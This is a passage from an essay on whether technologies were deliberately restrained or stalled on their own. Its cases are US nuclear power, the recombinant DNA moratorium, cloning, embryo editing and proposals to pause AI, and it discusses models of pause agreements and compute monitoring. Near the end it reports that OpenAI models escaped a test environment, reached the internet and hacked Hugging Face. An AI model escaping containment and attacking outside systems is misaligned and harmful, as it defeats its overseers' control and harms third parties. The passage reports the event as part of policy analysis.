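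By a rough calculation, slower growth in electricity demand contributed about as much to nuclear power's shortfall as its smaller-than-forecast market share. If electricity use had kept growing at 7% a year from 1973 to 2000, it would have reached 6.2 times its 1973 level. At 3% a year, it would have reached 2.2 times that level, or about 36% of what the old trend implied. Nuclear power's 20% share in 2000 was also about 36% of the share the AEC had forecast. Reactors therefore produced around 13% of the electricity that the 7% trend and the AEC forecast together implied.

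Demand may have mattered less than this if the AEC already expected growth to slow, or more, because a slow-growing market gives a new technology few chances to replace working plants.

Weak demand explains the later years less well. Independent companies and other non-utility generators produced 71 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 and almost 400 billion in 1995. The increase is about as much as 40 large reactors would produce at today's operating rates. Some of it may have replaced electricity from utilities, but investors were clearly paying for new power plants and choosing types other than nuclear. By then nuclear power's problem was its cost, which regulation had raised.

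| Cause | Reactors under construction in 1979 | Reactors never ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth in demand | Large effect, through spare capacity | Probably the largest cause until the early 1980s, weaker afterwards |
| Interest rates near 20% | Large but brief | Little effect, since orders had already stopped |
| Regulation and opposition before 1979 | Raised costs and caused delays | Probably substantial, and lasting |
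| The accident and the response to it | Large effect on delays, uncertain effect on cancellations | None before 1979, but may have discouraged a revival |
| Poor planning and management | Large at some sites | Made nuclear power look like a bad investment |

On this evidence, American nuclear power was partly restrained and partly stalled. Reactors were workable, and in the early 1970s utilities wanted many of them. New safety rules then made reactors slower and more expensive to build, but weaker demand would have stopped most orders for a time even under the old rules. Restraint probably did more to prevent a recovery than to start the decline. How much more depends on what reactors would have cost in the 1990s under stable rules, and estimates of that cost rely on evidence from countries with very different electricity industries.

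### Attempts to build again

In 2012 the NRC licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and construction began the next year. The estimated cost rose from $14 billion originally to $25 billion by 2020. Both reactors were running by 2024. The owners of a similar pair at V.C. Summer in South Carolina abandoned construction in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Workers at the two sites installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assume. After more than thirty years without new projects, few people in the country had experience building reactors, so earlier restraint may also have contributed to these overruns.

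Government policy now strongly favours nuclear power. The United States aims to quadruple its nuclear capacity by 2050, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, reports that the administration is also expanding the Biden administration's subsidies with grants and guarantees. AIER would prefer to end the subsidies, and compares the industry's position now to its position in the 1950s. If utilities start ordering reactors again, it will be hard to tell how much of the change came from faster licensing and how much from public money.

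The history of Three Mile Island's other reactor suggests that buyers matter as well. Unit 1 was undamaged in the 1979 accident, but technical problems, lawsuits and local opposition kept it closed until 1985. It then ran until 2019, although its licence lasted until 2034. According to Pell, Hearty and Allard (2022), in *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close?*, the owner shut it mainly because it couldn't compete with cheap natural gas and subsidised renewable energy. In 2024 the owner announced a plan to restart it and sell the electricity to Microsoft.

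## Restraint attempted early: recombinant DNA, cloning and embryo editing

American utilities were already running dozens of reactors when the building boom ended. Scientists and governments have tried to hold back three other technologies much earlier in their development: recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining genes from different organisms), human reproductive cloning and embryo editing. A young technology has few customers or investors to defend it, so restraint should be easier. But its short record makes it harder to tell whether the technology would have worked or whether anyone would have paid for it.

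### The 1974 moratorium

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to join bacterial genes to a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One possible next step was to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, heard about the plan and telephoned to object. Berg had postponed that step by the autumn, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, a history by the former NIH director Fredrickson (1991).

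Two years later, the work became much easier. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. They joined two plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA), each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the result into *E. coli*. Boyer described the experiment at a conference in June 1973, and the next morning the attendees voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers.

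The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One was making plasmids that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA, which might spread cancer genes through gut bacteria. The paper asked scientists only to weigh "carefully" a third type, linking animal DNA to bacterial DNA. The pause was voluntary and covered only the first two types, though AI Impacts describes it as a ban on all recombinant DNA experiments.

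Recombinant DNA technology was plainly workable, since several laboratories had already used it, and scientists wanted it. Berg and his ten co-signatories knew of groups planning new experiments, and accepted that some worthwhile ones might never happen. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama was already doing experiments of the first type, and promised to stop them in a 16-page memorandum to hundreds of colleagues. The moratorium therefore changed the work of at least one scientist who supported it.

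### Asilomar and the rules that followed

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume the paused experiments. Berg chose the guests, about 90 of them American, and 16 journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the end. On the third evening, a law professor alarmed the scientists by explaining who might be liable if an experiment hurt someone. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Four or five people opposed the final recommendations, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without such detailed restrictions.

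*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), published that June, recommended a level of containment for each kind of experiment. Scientists doing the safest experiments had to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench, while the most dangerous experiments needed air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. The riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria and plasmids that could barely multiply outside a laboratory.

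A few experiments stayed off limits altogether:

- copying DNA from highly dangerous disease organisms
- copying DNA that contained toxin genes
- growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make harmful products

The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the recommendations as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. Formal guidelines followed in 1976.

The moratorium lasted seven months, from the letter's publication in *Science* on 26 July 1974 to the vote. Some scientists waited longer, because high-containment laboratories were scarce and someone had to develop the weakened bacteria first. Fredrickson writes that the rules were not substantially relaxed until the end of 1978, more than four years after the letter. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that most recombinant DNA experiments were by then unregulated, and that pupils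 were doing some of them in good high schools.

Any lasting effect of the moratorium on the field's growth is hard to find. Berg (2004) estimates in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments in thirty years, without any documented harm to public health. Useful products arrived later than people at Asilomar had predicted. Berg and Singer attribute this delay to the unexpected difficulty of manipulating genes for practical purposes, so it was a stall rather than a result of restraint. The moratorium probably delayed some virus researchers by a few years, though nobody seems to have measured this, and a delay of that size would be barely visible in the history of the whole field.

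### Why the pause was easy to keep

Berg and Singer report that everyone observed the moratorium, although many scientists objected to it. Nobody inspected laboratories, so their claim rests largely on what people in the field knew about each other. They knew a lot, because few laboratories could do the work and researchers talked about their plans. Pollack, for example, had heard of Berg's plan because one of Berg's students discussed it at a summer course. Scientists also had little reason to break the moratorium in secret, since they get credit for a discovery only by publishing it. A company or an army might have more reason to, since a company can profit from a process it never describes and an army may prefer to keep its capabilities secret.

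Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study of whether the episode could guide work on AI risk, notes that NIH funded most of the research and made the guidelines a condition of its grants. Companies didn't have to follow the guidelines but did. People had also kept to the earlier moratorium, even though it wasn't a condition of funding.

The request was also fairly modest. The committee kept its list of postponed experiments short partly so that other scientists would accept it, and most people at Asilomar wanted the work to resume. They voted to resume it before they had much evidence that it was safe. Another conference concluded only in 1977 that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. Asilomar therefore doesn't show what these scientists would have done if the risks had kept looking serious and the only safe course had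 been to give up the field.

Grace finds the answer unclear. Some attendees thought nobody should ever constrain science, and many wanted to write their own rules before the government did. Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. People with that bias can agree to a short pause but might not agree to a permanent one.

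Berg doubted the Asilomar approach would work for later disputes. The scientists doing the research had raised the alarm and reached a decision before their opponents organised. They also left human genetic engineering off the agenda, partly because it seemed far away. He thought a similar meeting about stem cells or inherited genetic changes would end in acrimony, because economic interests and religious convictions divide people on those subjects in ways that better containment can't resolve.

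### Human cloning

Governments, not researchers, took the lead in restricting human cloning. In February 1997 Ian Wilmut and his colleagues at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. They had removed the nucleus, which holds most of a cell's DNA, from a sheep's egg and replaced it by fusing the egg with an udder cell. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning humans. In 2001 Britain criminalized reproductive cloning, which aims to produce a baby, and dozens of other countries have banned it. The United States still has no federal law against it, but several states ban it, and the FDA, the drug regulator, says anyone who wants to try it needs the agency's permission.

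Nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. Grace's 2022 list of restrained technologies includes human cloning, but the animal record suggests another explanation, which is that cloning often fails. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs. In 2005 a South Korean team transferred 1,095 cloned embryos into 123 dogs and got two puppies, one of which died after three weeks.

Primates were even harder to clone. The first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method were two healthy macaques, which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai announced only in January 2018. Both came from the cells of a fetus, though the team had also tried cells from adult monkeys.

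| Source of the DNA | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Pregnancies | Live births | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal cells | 79 | 21 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Adult cells | 181 | 42 | 22 | 2 | 0 |

Copying a living person would require that person's own cells, so the second row is more relevant. At a clinic with the same results, 22 women would become pregnant and none would have a child who survived. The numbers are too small to prove that adult cells work worse. If every embryo had the same chance of survival, both survivors would still have come from the fetal group about 9% of the time. But even in the fetal group, only 2.5% of embryos led to a surviving animal. In 2024 the same institute reported a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years, the only survivor from 11 transferred embryos.

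Demand also seems to have been low. A couple who can't produce eggs or sperm can use a donor's, which is far safer and gives them a child related to one of them. A few people did want clones, or at least wanted publicity for claiming to make them. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by a religious group that believes extraterrestrials created humans, said it had produced a cloned baby, but it never let anyone test the claim. Dog owners now pay around $50,000 to clone a pet, which suggests that some bereaved parents might pay to clone a child. But a pet company can go through many failed pregnancies for each success, which would be much harder to accept in humans.

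Low demand and high failure rates could probably have kept human cloning very rare, and perhaps absent, without any bans. This only partly supports the stall explanation, because high failure rates are partly an ethical obstacle. A clinic that didn't care what happened to the women or the babies could have kept trying. Researchers improved their methods in monkeys through repeated attempts, which the bans prevent in humans. The first stage of human cloning does work, since a team in Oregon cloned human embryos in 2013 and grew them for long enough to extract stem cells. If results in monkeys keep improving, the bans will explain more of the absence of human cloning each year, and technical difficulty will explain less.

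### The first edited babies

Embryo editing changes the DNA of an embryo a few days old or younger, and the person it becomes can pass the change on. Scientists disapproved of the idea long before they could do it well. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that many of their colleagues thought nobody should even consider inherited changes without complete assurance of safety. Scientists gave up very little by holding back then, because the tools were so crude. They had more to give up after 2012, when researchers introduced CRISPR, a method that guides a cutting enzyme to a chosen place in the DNA. In April 2015, Chinese scientists reported using it on human embryos that could not have become babies.

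That December an international summit in Washington concluded that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be irresponsible until there was broad public agreement and better evidence of safety. The same month, Congress barred the FDA from considering any application to try it and has kept the ban in force since.

The restraint held for about three and a half years after the first CRISPR experiments on embryos. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third baby was later born to another couple. Avaz's *Kineski "doktor Frankenštajn" vjeruje da su ljudi sada spremni* recounts that the reaction was overwhelmingly hostile and that a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years for deceiving the medical authorities.

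In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium, initially of perhaps five years, on pregnancies with edited embryos. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it first gave notice and consulted the public. In May 2025 three organisations that represent researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Neither proposal became a binding treaty, so the restraint still depends on national laws and on what scientists think of each other.

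### What a breach reveals

He Jiankui's experiment was a failure of restraint, but it is very useful for identifying restraint. The three births ruled out an explanation that was still arguable before 2018, that there were no edited babies because nobody knew how to make one. Benjamin Hurlbut, an American scholar who has known He for years, told The New York Times that the work on the embryos was not technically very complex, in remarks that Avaz carried in translation. *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) describes He as little known and working at a recently founded institution. If someone in that position could do it, many better-equipped laboratories presumably could have too, and their inactivity needs another explanation.

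The experiment is weaker evidence about whether editing was good enough to be useful. It showed that an edited embryo can become a living child, which is a low standard. A couple trying to avoid an inherited disease would want an accurate edit that reached every cell and caused no new mutations, and the experiment didn't show that anyone could provide one. Similarly, a nuclear-powered bomber that could just get off the ground was much more feasible than one that would be useful as a weapon.

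A breach also shows that someone wanted the technology, though it may not show who. He Jiankui clearly wanted to be first. The parents agreed to take part, but that doesn't show how many people would choose embryo editing if it were legal and they had to pay for it.

Breaches are most informative when they happen soon after a ban and the person responsible has no unusual advantages. Someone who breaks a ban after thirty years may be using tools that didn't exist for the first twenty-five. If nobody breaks it, researchers learn little, because an effective ban and a ban on something impossible both produce no breaches. This is why cloning is harder to judge than embryo editing. Clonaid's claim to have cloned a baby would have settled whether human cloning was workable if the company had let someone test the child.

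### Companies and customers

The companies that have since entered the field are better evidence of demand. In 2025 reporters identified three American start-ups interested in editing embryos for pregnancy: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. According to Business Standard (2025), Preventive had raised about $30 million to study whether editing could prevent serious genetic diseases, and said it would not start human trials until it had established that the method was safe.

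Two of the three soon closed. Bootstrap Bio stopped work in late 2025. Undark (2026) reports that Manhattan Genomics shut in March 2026 because of what its co-founder Cathy Tie called "co-founder conflict". An article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a watchdog group, says the two companies closed because of money problems and internal conflict. The ban does not appear to have stopped them, but it could have contributed without anyone mentioning it, because it must be harder to raise money for a product that the regulator may not even consider.

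Tie then started Origin Genomics in New York. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes how the company's scientists take stem cells from donated embryos that carry disease mutations and test which editing tools can safely correct the mutations. The American ban doesn't stop this because it applies to pregnancies, not privately funded laboratory work. Tie hopes to collect enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban.

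One couple who donated embryos, Nicole and Asaf Ezra, also invested in the company. Nicole has an inherited condition that causes growths in the gut, which can become cancerous, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. On average, half of such a couple's embryos don't inherit the mutation, so a clinic can test them all and transfer a healthy one. The Ezras tried this, but several rounds produced only one healthy embryo, and that pregnancy miscarried. Editing would give them more embryos to use, which makes them real potential customers. But most couples at risk can have a healthy child without editing, so Tie's figure of hundreds of millions of people with inherited diseases is a poor guide to how many would need it.

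Demand would be much larger if parents wanted to choose traits such as height or intelligence. Tie says she has no interest in that. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR he doesn't think the companies are being honest and said they are really in the business of improving babies.

Restraint could also displace embryo editing to other countries. Preventive has looked at places that permit research on it, such as the United Arab Emirates, because the United States bans its use. Alta Charo, a bioethicist, fears that patients will travel to clinics in countries with looser rules. So far this is only a plan and a fear, but if a clinic abroad produced a healthy child, American companies could argue strongly that the ban was only sending patients elsewhere.

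China's attitude is less settled than He Jiankui's prison sentence suggests. He now lives in a state-supported research park north of Beijing, where he gives interviews and says he experiments only on mice. The authorities have taken his passport, but he says a government-funded medical academy recently offered him a job. Hurlbut thinks the government sees him as a potential asset.

McCarthy, writing for CNN in July 2026, calls He Jiankui the only researcher known to have edited embryos for implantation. If that is right, other researchers have held back for nearly eight years since he broke the restraint. That doesn't fit a simple version of the competition view, in which one group's breach forces its rivals to follow. But the three edited children gave China no advantage that a rival would have needed to match.

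Other embryo-editing experiments may have gone unreported. He Jiankui's came to light because he wanted the credit, but someone who edited an embryo for a paying couple might prefer to keep quiet. McCarthy's article is about a girl who died in a different kind of gene-editing experiment, a 2025 trial at a leading Shanghai hospital of a treatment that would not have changed any genes she passed on. The hospital's ethics board concluded that the treatment was involved in her death, but neither the doctors nor their institutions made the death public. Journalists reported it the following year.

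## Why restraint is harder to achieve in advance

Scientists have to decide whether to hold back from editing embryos before anyone knows how much harm or good it would do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course cheaply but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, firms have built factories, customers depend on the product, and changing course is slow and expensive.

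One of Collingridge's examples was the car. A British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Restricting cars would have been fairly easy then, but the commissioners had little idea what a restriction should prevent. He advised people to expect such mistakes and prefer choices they can reverse later.

### Acting without knowing the outcome

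A historian already knows whether a technology worked, but someone who wants to stop one has to pick a target that would otherwise go ahead. In the first version of the 200-technology example, a historian can exclude the technologies that stalled on their own and report a success rate of 30%. A campaigner who can't tell which technologies are viable has only a 15% chance of stopping one with a given campaign. Campaigners who oppose a technology that would have stalled anyway will also tend to mistakenly credit their methods and use them again on a technology that works.

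Campaigners must also persuade people before there is any harm to show them. Before the atomic bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged other physicists to keep their research on nuclear fission secret, and he warned policymakers. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites Grace's finding that his success was limited or ambiguous at best.

Governments considered bold plans for controlling nuclear technology between 1944 and 1951. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations, an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. By then people had seen what the bomb could do, but the United States already had it. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

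Dafoe thinks rivals eventually defeat restraint. Historians can study cases in which no rival happened to interfere, but someone planning restraint has to win the rivals' cooperation or make restraint work without it.

Many past slowdowns also had causes that nobody could arrange in advance. Maas's examples include infighting that delayed India's nuclear weapons programme and conflicts of interest among the French elite that ended the country's hovertrains. Those were stalls, but real restraint has also depended on luck. Kennedy could give up the nuclear bomber with little loss because he had missiles, and regulators tightened reactor rules after an accident. Campaigners can't count on an accident happening, though they can prepare to make use of one.

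### Calls to pause AI

People are now trying to exercise restraint in advance with AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called for a public and verifiable pause of at least six months, in which all AI laboratories would stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

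The developers carried on. Six months later Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept technology executives from stopping, and that he had never expected the letter to stop them. The institute's press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), pointed instead to political changes since March, including a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law and hearings in Congress. The letter may have contributed to these changes, but politicians were also reacting to the sudden popularity of ChatGPT.

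In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further, releasing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have also called for a global moratorium on the most advanced AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*).

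Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting development, have worked out what a ban might involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as many. Inspectors would monitor any group of more than 16 leading AI chips (16 cost about $500,000 in total). Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist.

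In 2026 AI developers themselves began to discuss slowing down. On 4 June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, a report on AI systems that help to build their own successors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes the report as a call for the leading laboratories to slow down or pause, but the report is more conditional. Anthropic wrote that having the option of a pause would be good, and that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. No system for verifying this exists, so the offer didn't require Anthropic to stop anything. Anthropic thought that pausing alone would mainly change who was in the lead.

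The Fudan article also notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public a few days earlier. That makes the company's motive harder to judge, though it doesn't show the offer was insincere.

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. The company paused its testing while it improved security, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. The same month, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

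The employees did not ask for a pause, and they disagreed about how useful the tools would be. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed anyway because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the general idea in statements to CNN, according to Gold's (2026) *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

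Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). World leaders called for pacing and coordination at the United Nations later that month. In a *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre welcomed this but said the situation urgently needed practical solutions.

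Endorsing a slower pace does not by itself slow development. The clearest acts of restraint so far have been narrower, such as OpenAI's pause in testing. Earlier in 2026, the US government blocked the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds, and both companies complied until it reversed the orders. These decisions temporarily restricted deployment and testing, but they didn't require the industry as a whole to stop developing better models.

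### Conditions that AI mostly lacks

In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas lists features that seem to have helped past actors hold back on their own. Some technologies took a long time to build, had an uncertain payoff and offered nothing profitable to sell along the way. Sometimes a single institution controlled the work, or the public disliked the technology. Maas judges these features absent or weaker in AI. He also thinks AI lacks many of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible.

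AI companies can sell each model while they build the next, whereas the nuclear bomber's developers depended on one customer. No single AI company can stop the others.

Maas published the essay in 2022, and some of these conditions have changed. By September 2023, the Future of Life Institute was citing polls that showed widespread concern about AI, so public aversion may now be a stronger force. But the financial incentive has also grown. According to the Fudan article, Anthropic's share filing reportedly valued the company at close to $1 trillion, and its investors would stand to lose a great deal from a long halt.

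Grace argues that people set the standard for restraint too high, since slowing AI a lot would generally be enough, without stopping it completely. Drug regulators aim for safety and accept slowness as a side effect, and she says the same approach would work for AI. But a drug company earns little from a drug it can't sell, whereas an AI company can use an unreleased model to write code and do research. A rule that covered only sales would therefore leave much of the incentive to build these models in place.

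Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, makes a more specific case. He concedes that people can do AI research remotely and that finished models spread easily as software. But the leading models need large numbers of expensive chips, and at several stages of chip production only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. A government therefore has few businesses to watch. It can also enforce rules where researchers live, even if they do the work elsewhere.

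He adds that policymakers can't be sure AI's promised economic benefits are real, because promoters of other technologies make similar promises. This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, so officials can look at results as well as promises.

Heninger expects money and talent to move to other fields during a long pause, slowing the discovery of algorithms that let developers train a model with fewer chips. That is plausible while people do most of the research, but it would be less reassuring if existing AI systems could continue the work themselves.

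### How governments could lose the option

The advantages Heninger describes may not last. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they want to. He assumes a plan much like the one his colleagues at MIRI proposed. Governments would ban the largest training runs, move chips into monitored data centres, restrict some research and check that other countries were doing the same. These measures would matter less to governments that accepted weaker assurance, such as companies' legal liability for harm.

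The plan concentrates on training because training is much easier to control than the use of finished models. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but they can run the finished model on a few. A government that lets someone train a dangerous model may later have to monitor thousands of small sites. The developer could promise to delete the model, but nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that no copies remain.

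Barnett describes 15 developments that would make restraint harder and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; radically new methods; the creation or release of catastrophically dangerous models; the release of models that can run without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips or new production; training across many small sites; failed research restrictions; dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
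| Possible | Tampering with chip monitoring; company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Restraint is hard to achieve in advance partly because algorithms keep getting more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose governments ban training runs larger than one-hundredth of the size that is dangerous today. A permitted run could produce an equally dangerous model after about four years at the slower rate, or in less than 14 months at the faster one.

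Barnett's main conclusion is that governments may pass a point of no return without noticing. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and before a model is trained, nobody knows what it will be able to do. He therefore recommends acting before the danger is clear, by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and starting talks between the United States and China. This resembles Collingridge's advice to keep choices reversible.

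The paper gives no probabilities, so a government can't use it to estimate how quickly the option is disappearing. The argument for acting before clear evidence arrives could also justify precautions against many technologies that would have stalled anyway. The argument is more persuasive for AI because AI already works, and because Barnett's measures would cost much less than a halt.

### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

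Even if governments agreed to a pause in time, it might become harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and their computing power keeps doubling every six months.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. That is longer than its six-month lag because it makes most of its progress by copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. If it starts cheating later, it has more computing power and catches up sooner, so the leader has less time to detect the cheating and respond, even though the gap between their models hasn't changed.

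Gan then asks when both countries would choose to cooperate. In the main example, each receives a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, and a country that cheats successfully receives 3.2. Let *m* be the rate at which monitoring would detect cheating, in detections per month, and *w* the number of months available to respond. The chance of detecting the cheating in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A country caught cheating ends up in a race, so cheating doesn't pay if

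*mw* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will accept monitoring if *m* exceeds 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. At that rate, the countries need at least 6.9 months to respond.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring rate needed | Can cooperation continue? |
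|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the limit falls to 10.9 months. It rises to 25.5 months if both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it.

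Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says no evidence guides some of the values behind them, so these dates are not forecasts. Gan also assumes in this example that passing a paused leader is a decisive advantage. In the same model, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the leader during a three-year pause, but the leader would still reach the final milestone first after restarting.

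The more reliable result is that the ability to cheat can grow unnoticed even if the gap between two countries' AI models stays fixed. An agreement that also limited the growth of computing power would reduce this problem. The model gives the competition view a specific mechanism, but it also includes factors negotiators could change, such as the cost of monitoring and the time needed to respond.

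### Adaptive speed limits

Restraint could take forms other than a pause. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models the Collingridge dilemma mathematically, with a regulator who doesn't know whether a technology is beneficial or harmful. People can learn about it by expanding its use or by waiting for side effects to appear. Expansion is risky because nobody can reverse it, but waiting delays any benefits.

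The model has one regulator and one company. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks, because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it gains unusually large rewards from success. Under an adaptive speed limit, the regulator caps how far the company can expand the technology by each date and revises the cap as evidence arrives. The company faces no penalty below the cap and can't exceed it.

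The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the company might learn and all the risk preferences the model allows. In the worst case, the company knows no more than the regulator, so the regulator can't do better than follow its own plan. If the company has private information and chooses to go slower, society is better off on average.

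Suppose society gains 10 if the technology is good and loses 10 if it is bad, while the company also gains 10 if it is good but loses only 2 if it is bad. If neither would learn anything by waiting, society should expand only if the chance that the technology is good exceeds 50%, but the company will expand if it exceeds about 17%. Whenever the company would hold back, society should too.

The paper also shows that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the policy is the only one with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to replace later. That matters for restraint because companies may ignore a rule they expect the government to abandon.

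The model leaves out rival countries and assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that people still have to decide where to set the limits, who should set them and how to monitor them. Their result helps a government that already has control but doesn't show how to gain that control.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also judge the 2023 pause letter premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. That version of their paper is dated 2 June 2026, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack the following month. One attack doesn't prove them wrong about 2023. But a precaution can be reasonable even if the harm never comes, so we can't tell from the later safety record alone whether a pause was worth trying.

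### Recording expectations now

If AI progress slows in a few years, people will disagree about whether anyone chose the slowdown. Researchers can make that dispute easier to settle by recording now what they expect to happen without new restraint. The record should include chip orders, electricity contracts, planned spending on data centres, and forecasts of computing power. It should also state which existing rules the forecasters assume will continue, since restrictions such as chip export controls already affect expected progress.

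Forecasts of ability are useful too. One common measure is the length of the software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system can complete half the time. Anthropic reports that this length used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four, and that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours about March 2026. Researchers could project both doubling rates forward from 12 hours and record the resulting range of forecasts today.

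| Doubling time | March 2027 | March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 39 hours | 129 hours |
| Four months | 96 hours | 768 hours |

A result well below 129 hours in March 2028 would need an explanation, but the cause could be the test itself. METR, which runs the test, has said that a later Claude model was already near the limit of what the test could measure. Researchers need longer tasks, because otherwise flat results may show only that the test lacks questions hard enough for newer models. They also need to measure unreleased models where they can, because a company that withholds its best model will seem to have slowed down even if its research has not.

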